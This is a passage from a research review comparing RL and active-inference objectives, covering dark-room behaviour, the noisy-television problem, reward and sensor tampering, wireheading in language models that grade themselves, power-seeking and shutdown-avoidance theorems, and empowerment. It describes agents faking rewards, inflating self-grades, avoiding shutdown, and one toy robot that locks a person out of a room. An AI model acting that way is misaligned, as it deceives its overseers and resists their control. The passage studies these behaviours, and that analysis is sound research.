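An appendix shows that the agent sought a dark room even in the unstable games. In Doom, it learned to get killed as soon as possible because dying returned it to a familiar starting scene, so the researchers had to make it invulnerable during training. In Tetris, it quickly stacked pieces into a single tower to end the game. All rewards in Tetris are zero or negative, so a short game also accumulates less negative reward than a long one. The researchers fixed this by resetting the board after a loss while continuing the episode and the agent's record of past states. The humanoid needed less intervention, since with episodes of fixed length it still learned to avoid falling from the cliff and the pedestal, although the treadmill became difficult.

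Adding SMiRL to the task reward sped up learning to walk and reduced falls. A designer can also seed the model with chosen states. When Berseth and colleagues seeded it with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged Tetris blocks in a checkerboard pattern. The seeded model works rather like a preference distribution, except that it keeps learning. If a designer supplied 100 pictures and the agent then saw 500 others, the supplied pictures would make up only a sixth of the model's data.

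A later test was less encouraging. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) added a SMiRL bonus to a planning agent that shared its environment with a predator. The bonus was meant to teach the agent to wait at the entrance, but the agent didn't learn to do so. The paper attributes this to SMiRL penalizing every surprise alike, whether or not it is dangerous. The implementation may also be at fault. It used the planner's prediction error as a stand-in for how rare a state was, and the printed formula has the opposite sign from SMiRL's, so an agent that maximized it as printed would seek surprise.

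### Agents that switch between order and novelty

Since surprise minimizers do well in chaotic worlds and novelty seekers in quiet ones, several researchers have tried to combine them. Adding the two rewards doesn't work because one is the negative of the other, so a weighted sum still makes the agent only seek surprise or only avoid it. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) gives the two aims to two policies that take turns. The Explore policy tries to leave the Control policy in surprising situations, and the Control policy tries to make them predictable again. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a single network on both aims instead, because contests between two policies are hard to train.

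Both methods alternate on a fixed schedule, whereas the agent in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* chooses at the start of each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. It learns from experience which choice moves the entropy of its states further from that of a random agent, in either direction. For example, suppose the entropy is 10 for a random agent, 9.5 when the agent avoids surprise, and 14 when it seeks surprise. Avoiding surprise changes the entropy by 5 percent and seeking it by 40 percent, so the agent will mostly seek surprise.

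In experiments in a static maze, a pure surprise minimizer stood still, as the dark-room argument predicts, while the novelty seeker and the adaptive agent consistently reached the goal. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise minimizer caught the butterflies, since a caught butterfly can't move, and the novelty seeker left them alone.

The score measures how much the agent can change the disorder around it, not whether anyone wants that change. On a small map with butterflies, catching them and avoiding them changed the entropy by about the same amount, so the score did not clearly favor the useful behavior. An agent that could mess up a tidy house more easily than it could tidy a messy one would choose to mess up the tidy one.

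### The noisy television

Agents that seek surprise can get stuck too. If an agent's reward equals its prediction error, a television showing random static will hold its attention forever, because no amount of learning makes the next picture predictable. With eight equally likely pictures, the agent receives 2.08 nats per step while watching and nothing while looking at a wall. The falling blocks in Tetris are a similar source of surprise, and Berseth and colleagues observe that a novelty seeker in an unstable world can be satisfied with watching it change.

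*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the effect in a four-room maze, where the agent's observations in one room included a random number redrawn at every step. An agent with an RND novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as SGCRL, which learns to reach a single goal without such a bonus. The RND agent also visited 91 percent of the possible combinations of place and number, compared with 36 percent for SGCRL. The noise distracted the RND agent more than it trapped it, since success rates fell by only about 11 percent with the bonus and 8 percent without it.

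An agent rewarded for information gain may lose interest in random noise, depending on what the information is about. Suppose a screen turns red or green at random, and an agent starts out considering all possible odds equally likely. Its first look provides an expected 0.19 nats of information about the odds. After 100 looks, split evenly between red and green, the next provides about 0.005. The prediction error is still about 0.69 nats per look, so an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching, while one rewarded for information about the odds moves on. Berseth and colleagues likewise note that methods that reward an agent for reducing uncertainty about its model's parameters avoid the problem with noise.

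The information gain in expected free energy is usually about hidden states, so its value here depends heavily on how the designer models the screen. If the model treats the color as noise, like the random lamp in the last section, looking at it gives no information. If the model instead treats the color as part of the state of the world, each look removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty about that state, and because the color changes before the next look, the agent always has more to learn. Such an agent would turn away from the screen to an outcome that teaches it nothing only if $C$ made that outcome more than twice as probable as either color. With a thousand equally likely pictures on the screen, the outcome would have to be more than a thousand times as probable as any one picture.

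## Tampering with the signal

An agent that prefers darkness doesn't need to find a dark room if it can cover its own camera. Similarly, an agent that works for reward doesn't need to do the work if it can tamper with whatever produces the reward. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whether its objective scores a reward, a sensor reading, the state of the world, or the agent's own belief about that state. Each of these allows a different kind of tampering.

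### Changing the reward, or what it measures

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two kinds of tampering: changing the program that computes an agent's reward, and feeding that program false information about the world. Its main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a person on the grid, the person corrects the program. The grid also has a tile for rocks and a tile for diamonds, and standing on either one switches the reward for that object between −1 and +1.

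The best plan for an ordinary reward maximizer is to set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and push everything into the goal area. With two rocks and one diamond there, it receives a reward of 3 at every step, while an agent that collects only the diamond receives 1. The agent is still working correctly, because its return is the sum of whatever rewards the program gives at future steps, and changing the program to give higher rewards increases that sum. The incentive can arise whenever the agent is able to change the program in a way that raises the reward it receives.

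One remedy is to have the agent score every imagined future with the program it has now. Rewriting the program then gains it nothing, because the new version plays no part in choosing the plan. (Such an agent may still avoid the person who would correct it, which is a separate problem.)

This remedy doesn't protect the program's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the program rewards it for the diamonds that appear in the view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the view, which stay there as it moves, like pictures taped to a camera lens. By adding four fakes and walking to the goal area, the agent earns the maximum reward without altering the program. The fakes put the agent at a disadvantage if it needs the same camera to find its way, but not if the program has its own camera.

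An agent also has to work out that tampering would increase its reward, and its past rewards may not show this. Suppose an operator judges the agent's work and types in a number as the reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) points out that two models could fit all the rewards so far, one in which the reward is how satisfied the operator is and one in which it is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard. The models make different predictions about what would happen if the agent took over the keyboard, so an agent that finds both plausible has a reason to try it to find out which is right.

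Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that assigns each plan the lowest value that any of its plausible models gives it. The satisfaction model presumably gives a low value to seizing the keyboard, so this agent doesn't seize it. They describe both the concern about tampering and this argument that their agent would avoid it as informal, and think the argument needs more rigor before anyone relies on it.

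*AIXIjs* (2017), a set of simulations of idealized agents, includes an agent that discovers it can tamper with its reward signal. The agent searches a grid for a dispenser that gives a reward of 100, but one tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads about $10^{16}$. It searches normally until the tile is within its planning range of six steps, then heads straight for it. After it reaches the tile, every action gives the same reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

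### Four agents and a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that an agent can program to change its observations before it receives them. Their idealized agents have unlimited computation and learn which of all computable worlds they live in. The agents differ in what they value and how they weight the future.

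The reinforcement learner values rewards between 0 and 1, and can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let $p$ be its probability that the world contains a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Ignoring it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. The box is therefore the better choice once

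$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent needs to be 67 percent sure of the box at $\bar r = 0.5$ and 91 percent sure at $\bar r = 0.9$, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain.

The goal seeker tries to observe a particular sequence once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. If the box can fake the sequence in three steps and producing it without the box takes ten, the agent uses the box when the probability $p$ that the box works exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is under 1 percent.

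The prediction seeker scores a point each time it predicts its next input correctly. It misses points while learning about the world, because it learns through mistakes, each of which rules out about half of the remaining probability. Suppose it initially gives the true world a probability of one in a million and all the worlds with a box a combined probability of one in eight. It then takes about 3 mistakes to find out that there is a box, and about 20 to identify the true world. Once the agent thinks a box is more likely than not, it can program the box to output zeros and never make another mistake. The agent minimizes surprise by building its own dark room. The argument doesn't carry over directly to a planner with a fixed preference distribution, because that distribution may not favor zeros.

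The knowledge seeker tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The box shows it only what it programmed the box to show, which fits every world that contains a box. To narrow down those worlds, the agent has to look at the real one, so it won't use the box all the time. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

That conclusion seems too favorable. Their argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. The agent also values improbable inputs, so it has the noisy-television problem. In *AIXIjs*, two agents built on this principle stopped exploring to watch a tile that emitted random observations, while one rewarded for changes in its own beliefs explored normally. A knowledge seeker that never deceives itself would still have no reason to do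 what its owner wants.

Ring and Orseau's agents also differ in what they lose by tampering. The reinforcement learner can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, but the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see their environment. This matters once the environment can alter an agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a box then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, and it can watch for threats while collecting its fake reward. A prediction seeker makes prediction errors if it observes the environment, but its code may be modified if it doesn't. Ring and Orseau suspect that it will find the box appealing anyway. Using the box might make the agent easier to stop, unless it finds somewhere safe first.

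### Warming the thermometer

Designers of active inference planners usually attach fixed preferences to observations. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper about describing agency in AI systems, describes this as standard. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) describes such agents as able to "author their own sensorium", and compares this to how organisms shape their surroundings. Someone who wants a higher thermometer reading can light a stove, but they can also hold a lamp against the thermometer without heating the room.

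Suppose a robot is in a cold room with an accurate thermometer. It can turn on a heater, which warms the room 90 percent of the time, or hold a lamp against the thermometer, which always produces a "warm" reading but leaves the room cold. The robot's model represents both the room and the lamp, so there is no ambiguity, and its expected free energy is just the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes.

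| Preference | Heat the room | Warm the thermometer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for a "warm" reading | 0.021 | 0.051 | Heats |
| 99.9% for a "warm" reading | 0.367 | 0.001 | Tampers |
| 95% for a warm room | 0.021 | 2.996 | Heats |

With the 95 percent preference over readings, the robot uses the heater rather than the lamp. A reward maximizer rewarded for "warm" readings would use the lamp, because it works every time. The robot would also choose the lamp if it considered only the expected $-\ln C$, which is 0.051 for the lamp and 0.346 for the heater. But using the heater also provides 0.325 nats of expected information, because the robot will learn from the thermometer whether the heater worked, whereas it would learn nothing new from a thermometer under a lamp. The information term therefore protects against tampering here for much the same reason that the knowledge seeker avoids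 the delusion box.

This protection is limited, though. As the preference for "warm" gets sharper, the penalty for a "cool" reading grows, while the value of the information stays at 0.325 nats. The robot switches to the lamp when its preference passes about 96.3 percent. A better heater raises that threshold, to about 99.6 percent if the heater works 99 times in 100. Sharper preferences make a planner pursue its preferred outcome more reliably, but they also lead it to tamper when that outcome is a reading.

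A noisy thermometer strengthens the robot's incentive to tamper. Suppose the thermometer is right only 90 percent of the time in normal use but always reads "warm" under the lamp. At a preference of 95 percent, heating now scores 0.435 and the lamp still scores 0.051, so the robot tampers. It would heat the room only if its preference for "warm" were below about 69 percent. Most of the score for heating comes from the ambiguity term, which penalizes the thermometer's noise in normal use but adds nothing for the lamp, because the reading under the lamp is perfectly predictable.

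### Preferring a warm room

In the last row of the table, the preference is over the room's temperature instead of the reading. The robot predicts that the room will be cold if it uses the lamp, and it gives a cold room a preferred probability of only 5 percent, so the lamp scores $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. Sharper preferences now help. If the preferred probability of a warm room rises to 99.9 percent, the lamp scores 6.9 and heating scores 0.367, so the gap grows.

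Reinforcement learning has a close equivalent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* discusses Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its observations. In the grid with the fake diamonds, an agent that remembers taping a picture to its lens doesn't believe it is looking at a real diamond, so it gets no reward. Whether an agent has preferences over readings or over states therefore matters more for this problem than whether it maximizes reward or minimizes free energy.

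Making the preference about the room's state instead of the readings prevents tampering only if the agent's model represents the tampering. Suppose the robot's model has a single hidden state, "the room is warm", and the robot has learned that a "warm" reading always follows when it uses the lamp. It will conclude that the lamp warms the room. Using the lamp then scores 0.051 at a preference of 95 percent and 0.001 at 99.9 percent, the same as when the preference was about readings. At 99.9 percent, the robot tampers, but its model doesn't represent the action as tampering.

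*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that preferences over a modeled world require an accurate model, but replies that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair reply for gross errors, but the robot's error is subtler, because a model can predict every reading so far and still treat a warm room and a warm thermometer as the same thing. Training a model to predict observations favors distinguishing the two only if some later observation would differ. The robot has evidence that the lamp didn't warm the room if it has seen the reading fall after someone removed the lamp, but it may have none if the lamp has always stayed in place.

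Even if a learned model distinguishes the two, the designer may attach the preference to the wrong state, because it can be hard to tell what learned states represent. This is a problem of goal misgeneralization.

### Self-deception

If the agent's score depends on its beliefs about the room, it might change those beliefs instead of the room. It could erase its memory of using the lamp, or retrain its model to classify cold rooms as warm. Whether the agent would favor such a plan depends on which beliefs are used to score it.

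Suppose the robot scores a plan by what it expects to believe afterwards. A plan that leaves it certain that the room is warm scores 0.051, and one that leaves it exactly 95 percent confident scores 0. Lower scores are better, so this robot would aim to deceive itself into 95 percent confidence rather than certainty. If it scores plans with its present model instead, it predicts that deceiving itself would leave the room cold and its belief mistaken, so self-deception scores 2.996, the same as any other plan that leaves the room cold.

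The standard active inference planner is of the second kind, because it uses its current model to predict the hidden states that a plan would bring about. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* supports this in its analysis of belief-based rewards, assuming that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the agent takes into account that a changed model would change its later choices, it may have a reason to preserve the model. If it plans as though it will use its present model for all later choices, and also ignores what future models might reveal about the world, it has no reason to influence the model.

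Other designs are more vulnerable to tampering. The temperature agent had to believe it was warmer than it was in order to act, and it acted only to change its thermometer's reading. A lamp heating the thermometer would remove the prediction error just as effectively as real warmth, and if a reflex happened to move the lamp there, the agent would have no reason to move it away.

Agents that value a belief for its own sake can also deceive themselves by choosing which evidence to look at. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) simulates an agent that prefers to believe a certain claim and must choose between evidence for it and evidence against it. In one scenario, the favorable evidence would change the agent's beliefs more than the unfavorable evidence, and larger changes carry a larger penalty. The agent chose the favorable evidence up to a threshold, then switched to the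 unfavorable evidence. In a second scenario, it never switched. A designer can avoid giving an agent this motive by giving it preferences about the state of the world rather than about its own beliefs. People's reluctance to check bad news suggests that they have a similar motive.

### Tampering by agents that learn from reward

The arguments so far concern agents that foresee what tampering will do. Most reinforcement learners try actions without this foresight, and the training algorithm makes the actions that came before a high reward more likely.

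*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested for wireheading in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by having them grade their own work. Its theoretical part considers an agent that can always choose an action that yields the maximum reward of 1. If honest work can yield at most some lower reward, such as 0.2, the agent gives up at least the difference, here 0.8, with each honest action.

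In the experiment, each model trained for 500 rounds on classifying film reviews, doing simple arithmetic or summarizing news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer, and that grade was its reward. In another, it graded itself the same way, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In a third, the reward came from outside and the model did not grade itself.

Grade inflation was largest for summaries. When the models' own grades served as the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in training without self-grades. Grades exceeded quality by 0.92 on average. They still exceeded it by about 0.55 when they did not affect the reward, so the link between grade and reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, total inflation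 was only about 0.20. Mistral still got 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task while tampering with its reward.

These models could tamper unusually easily, since the grade was the entire reward and giving a high one took no skill. The experiment shows that ordinary training will lead models to exploit such an opening, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would look for a hidden one.

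Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a reward with a natural limit would be safer. The agent has three needs, a little like hunger, that grow with time. It satisfies them by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. The total drive, $D$, is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward at each step is the fall in $D$. Over an episode these rewards add up to $D$ at the start minus $D$ at the end. Since each need starts at 0.5, the total can't exceed $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$.

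The agent also earned a reward of up to 1 for its real task, which was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a small deduction for time. Metoyer then turned an otherwise useless action into a button that reset all three needs to zero. Agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

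This result does not maximize reward. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total, whether or not it presses the button. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a way to solve the task that earned at least 1.46 and included one or two button presses. The trained agents earned about 0.7. An analysis of incentives, like the one for the rocks and diamonds, would correctly predict that an ideal agent presses the button occasionally and completes the task, but PPO, the standard learning algorithm used to train the agents, did not find that behavior.

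The agents' choices stayed close to random, and at the slower rate of need growth they pressed the button less often than a random agent would, so it would also be misleading to call them addicted to it. Metoyer prefers to say that they never learned the task. The suggested explanation, which Metoyer didn't test, is that even random behavior presses the button about once in seven steps. This keeps the needs low and collects most of the available 0.75, leaving little more to gain from the needs, and the frequent small rewards for pressing may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

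The experiment uses reward learning on a homeostatic signal, which measures departures from a healthy state. It isn't active inference, because the agent has no preference distribution and doesn't plan with a generative model. But keeping the body in a healthy state is also the usual example of a goal in active inference, and the experiment shows that a bounded goal of this kind doesn't by itself protect a learner against signal tampering. Whether bounded goals restrain an agent from seeking power is a separate question. The results come from two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings, and they might change if the agent's choices were more or less random.

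In the first task, under one set of training conditions, the needs helped a great deal as long as the agent couldn't reset them. The agent solved the task in all 20 runs with the needs and no reset button, in 11 with the task reward alone, and in 1 with both the needs and the button. A penalty of 0.01 for each press raised that last figure to only 3, but a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20. Metoyer had predicted that at 0.1 the agents would keep pressing the button and mostly fail.

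## Seeking survival, resources and control as means

An agent can collect reward only while it is running, whether it does the work or tampers with the signal. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its return is 100 if it runs forever and 9.6 if someone switches it off after ten steps. Preventing the shutdown is therefore worth about 90, whatever the reward is for. Money, spare parts and influence over people are useful for similar reasons. But a robot that loses 1 at every step would get the highest return by shutting down immediately, so the argument requires a way to estimate how many goals favor staying on.

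### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, provide one for reward maximizers. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best return available from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front converts the return into an average per step. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays off and gets that state's reward, which is 0.5 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two rooms picks the better one and averages 2/3. With three rooms it averages 3/4.

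Their main results count how many reward functions favor each action. Any reward function can be rearranged by changing which states get which rewards. If one action opens up a set of futures that contains a relabeled copy of the futures another action opens up, then, under some conditions on the environment, at least as many rearrangements favor the first action as favor the second. This implies that, for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, most rearrangements make it best to avoid ending up in any given state forever. Being off is usually a state the agent would stay in forever, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

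Seeking power is not always optimal, even in this sense. In one example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of the reward functions. They also caution that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these theorems give little support to predictions of catastrophe. Power may help with many goals even if few agents pursue it, a gap that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also stresses. A catastrophe would further require agents to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also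 accumulate resources at others' expense. Following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume nothing about designers, who don't choose rewards at random and may be able to fix some of the dangers easily. He adds that the agents in these models are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet they have the simple psychology of a reinforcement learner and no moral understanding. The point about designers seems the most important. The point about psychology is weaker, because the theorems cover any reward function over states, including one that heavily penalizes harming people. Whether an agent gets such a reward depends on its designers and its training. Turner and colleagues agree that designers try to write good rewards,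 but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that this helps much in predicting what agents will do. We often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it ultimately wants. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

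### Pointing a planner at different targets

An active inference planner isn't exempt from this result just because it doesn't maximize reward. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the result to any decision rule that is "retargetable". Suppose that whenever a rule's settings make it choose from a set A, there are $n$ ways of rearranging those settings that make it choose from a set B instead, and these never produce the same new settings twice. Then at least $n$ times as many settings favor B as favor A. In Pac-Man, for example, A might be dying to a ghost and B might be surviving to reach a cherry or an apple. The result holds for agents that accept any outcome that is good enough, agents that choose at random with a bias towards better outcomes, and agents that minimize their utility. It doesn't hold for a rule that chooses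 dying to the ghost whatever its settings are.

The existing theorem covers rules that depend only on each option's expected utility, but expected free energy also depends on how spread out the outcomes are. The general definition doesn't involve utility, so we can check directly whether the planner meets it. The planner's risk term compares each outcome's predicted probability with its preferred probability. Relabeling the outcomes the same way in both distributions leaves this term unchanged, so swapping the preferred probabilities of two outcomes has the same effect on it as swapping their predicted probabilities.

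Suppose a robot can be certain of ending up off, in a workshop or in a garden, depending on its plan. Its designer assigns preferred probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent to these outcomes, in any order. Each plan then has a risk of $-\ln C$, where $C$ is the preferred probability of its outcome, so the three risks are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 nats. The reward maximizer in the table gets a reward of $\ln C$.

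| $C$ for off / workshop / garden | Reward maximizer | Planner | Planner with noisy sensors when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | Off | Off | Off |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | Workshop | Workshop | Workshop |
| 30 / 20 / 50 | Garden | Garden | Off |

Without sensor noise, both agents avoid "off" in two of the three cases, and the other three ways of assigning the same probabilities give the same proportion. The planner is therefore retargetable here, and it avoids shutdown for the same reason as the maximizer. Most available states are not "off", so most assignments give the highest preference to another state.

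The last column adds 0.69 nats of ambiguity to the workshop and the garden, as if a sensor there gave random readings. "Off" has no ambiguity, because the robot is sure it will sense nothing. In the last row, the garden scores 1.39 and "off" scores 1.20, so the robot prefers to be off, like an agent in a dark room. The counting argument fails because rearranging the preferences doesn't change which options are ambiguous.

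Soft preferences can make a planner avoid "off" more than a maximizer does. Suppose $C$ makes "off" ten times as probable as each of twenty other states, so "off" has a probability of one third. The maximizer chooses "off" because it is the most preferred state. The planner stays on because "off" scores 1.10, while a plan equally likely to end in any of the other twenty states scores 0.41, and lower is better. As with the dark room, the planner would choose "off" only if $C$ gave it a probability above one half. If the planner could also leave its shutdown to chance, its ideal plan would give it a one-in-three chance of being off.

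The result also depends on the agent's ability. Turner and Tadepalli point out that in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the well-known learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room under any of the rewards they consider, so switching between those rewards can't make it pursue anything outside. Algorithms that explore better can learn to leave. Similarly, a planner that can't work out how to avoid a switch is harmless, but improving its planning removes this protection. Turner and Tadepalli don't yet see how to apply their theorem to partially observed worlds with infinitely many states, which would include many realistic settings for active inference.

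### What active inference adds

An agent learns nothing while it is off, so the information term can keep it on even when its preferences favor "off". In the first row of the table, suppose the robot also has a lamp sensor that can read red, green or blank, and $C$ gives all three readings the same probability. In the workshop, the lamp would show the robot which of two possibilities it considers equally likely is true. This information lowers the workshop's score by 0.69 nats, from 1.20 to 0.51. That is below the 0.69 for "off", so the robot goes to the workshop. Once it knows the answer, the lamp gives it no more information, and "off" is again the better choice.

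A reward maximizer would stay switched on to learn the answer to a question only if the answer could earn it more reward. A planner that gets a bonus for learning might keep earning that bonus for a very long time in a world full of open questions. The bonus also gives the planner a reason to acquire better sensors, whatever its preferences are.

The planner's tie-break in favor of varied futures has a smaller effect. A planner with no preference between being on and off will tend to stay on, while a reward maximizer in the same position could stay on or switch off.

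People make the future harder to predict, which can give a planner a reason to control them. Suppose a household robot's $C$ assigns a 99 percent probability to a tidy room, and the person who lives there leaves it untidy one day in ten. Leaving the person alone scores 0.144 and locking them out of the room scores 0.010. The robot prefers the lower score, so it locks the door. A maximizer rewarded for tidiness would do the same. If $C$ instead assigns a tidy room 90 percent, leaving the person alone scores 0 and locking them out scores 0.105, so the robot leaves them alone. But if guests make the room untidy three days in ten, doing nothing scores 0.154, and the robot has a reason to bring the rate back down to one day in ten.

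A surprise-minimizing agent has a reason to control people even if its designer never specified order as a goal. A person who picks one of eight actions uniformly at random adds 2.08 nats of surprise per step. The agent can remove this surprise by confining the person or by going somewhere empty, whichever is easier. It has no general reason to survive, though, as SMiRL agents showed by deliberately dying in the game Doom.

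### Leventov's equation

Leventov equates minimizing expected free energy with instrumental convergence. Active inference doesn't fix how far ahead an agent should plan. Leventov takes the natural span to be the agent's whole life, which for an AI might have no fixed end. The total expected free energy is then infinite, but the agent can still make progress by getting better at making and carrying out long-term plans. Those improvements would help with almost any goal. Leventov also worries that an agent could come to believe that it is a free-energy minimizer and rank this belief above the preferences its designers gave it for safety.

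Better planning lowers expected free energy, but it also raises a reward maximizer's return, so it is an example of instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what many different goals have in common, but expected free energy scores plans for one set of preferences $C$ at a time. For some choices of $C$, the best plan is for the agent to be switched off.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) use a simulation in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* to show how much an agent's behavior depends on its preferences. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It can store 30 units of energy, uses one per step, gains 15 from a meal and dies at zero. Food comes and goes at random, and the agent has to stand on a source to tell whether it has any. The agent's preference distribution, $C$, gives every combination of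 place and energy the same probability, except that those with zero energy get a very low one.

Death lasts forever, so the planner needs a single number for the cost of all the steps it will spend dead. If $C(\text{dead})$ is the preferred probability of being dead, the consistent value is

$$G_{\text{dead}} = \frac{-\ln C(\text{dead})}{1-\gamma}$$

At a preferred probability of one in a million and $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is about 1,382. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it to 0, an agent that chose fairly randomly rated near-starvation above being well fed. Each step the agent survives adds risk or ambiguity to the total it minimizes, so if death adds nothing, dying early gives the lowest total. SMiRL agents had the same incentive to end their Tetris games early. At 1,382 the agent lived far longer but kept to a much smaller part of the grid. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100 for their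 main experiments, because at that value the agent avoided death and still explored.

The agent therefore tries to stay on because of its preferences, not because it minimizes expected free energy. A weaker version of Leventov's claim still holds, since when a planner's sensors work equally well everywhere, most ways of arranging its preferences favor staying on.

### Empowerment and the variety of paths

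Some researchers make options themselves the goal. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(a; o)$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions, $o$ is the observation that follows, and $I$ is their mutual information, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. Empowerment is the largest value of $I$ the agent can reach by adjusting how likely it is to choose each action sequence. A passenger in an elevator that obeys its buttons and serves eight floors has an empowerment of $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats. If the elevator stops at random floors, the future is just as varied, but empowerment is zero because the buttons don't affect it. An agent that is switched off also has zero empowerment, so an agent that maximizes empowerment seeks power by design. Turner and colleagues prefer their own measure, partly because empowerment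 requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead.

Under the maximum occupancy principle, which Moreno-Bote helped to develop, an agent tries to make its future path as varied as possible. In the version that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote test, only the variety of actions counts. An agent that chooses evenly among five actions gets $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats per step. A dead agent has only one "action", so it gets zero. This agent has no preference distribution, so nobody can make it seek the "off" state by changing its preferences, as they could with a planner.

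*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats active inference, empowerment and maximum occupancy as versions of one idea, which is to make something as varied as possible within a constraint. Under empowerment, the agent seeks observations that are varied but under its control. Under active inference, it seeks future states that are varied but controllable, and that also fit its model, which includes its preferences. Kiefer argues that active inference agents are therefore "empowered", and cites a proof that active inference reduces to empowerment when all plans carry the same risk.

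That conclusion needs care because the information gain in expected free energy is about hidden states. A robot can learn a lot about events from a newspaper without controlling them. To get from information to control, Kiefer treats the agent's plan as uncertain and adds a term that keeps the choice of plans varied. Kiefer acknowledges that expected free energy alone doesn't contain this term. A planner that picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy has no separate drive for control, though its preferences or curiosity may make control useful.

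Kiefer also doubts that a drive for variety can explain why agents try to stay alive. Maximum occupancy makes death unattractive by modeling it as a state in which nothing more happens. But a real body decays after death and can take far more arrangements than a living one, so an agent that wanted varied states should be drawn to death unless it already distinguished itself from its surroundings. The objection has less force when only variety in actions counts, as in the grid experiment, but this still requires deciding which actions belong to the agent.

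On the grid, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's active inference agent settled at one food source. At the most decisive setting they tested, it spent 99.8 percent of its time there and lived for an average of 4,883 steps. At the most random setting it visited both sources but lived for only 539. An empowerment maximizer that looked five steps ahead also stayed near one source. The maximum occupancy agent roamed when it was well fed and headed for food when its energy ran low. The fairest comparison is with an active inference agent tuned to live about as long:

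| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

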